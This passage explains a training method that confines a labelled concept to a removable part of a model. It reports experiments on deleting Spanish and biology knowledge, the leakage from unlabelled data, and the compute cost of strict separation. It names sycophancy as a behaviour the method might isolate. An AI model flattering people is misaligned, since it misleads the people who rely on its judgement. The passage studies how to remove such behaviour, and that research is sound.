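To test how much the method depends on labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it performed on Spanish like a model trained on only about 1 million. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is very small. The network might also direct unlabelled examples of sycophancy to the right part less easily, because sycophantic and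 genuine agreement can use exactly the same words, while English and Spanish use many different ones.

Strict separation can also weaken the model before anyone deletes anything. In the Wikipedia experiment, the complete model performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. Letting the two parts share more weights reduced this penalty to 30%, but the deletion then removed less of the model's biology knowledge. A developer also has to choose the concept and label examples of it before training, so this approach cannot isolate a behaviour that they notice only in the finished model.
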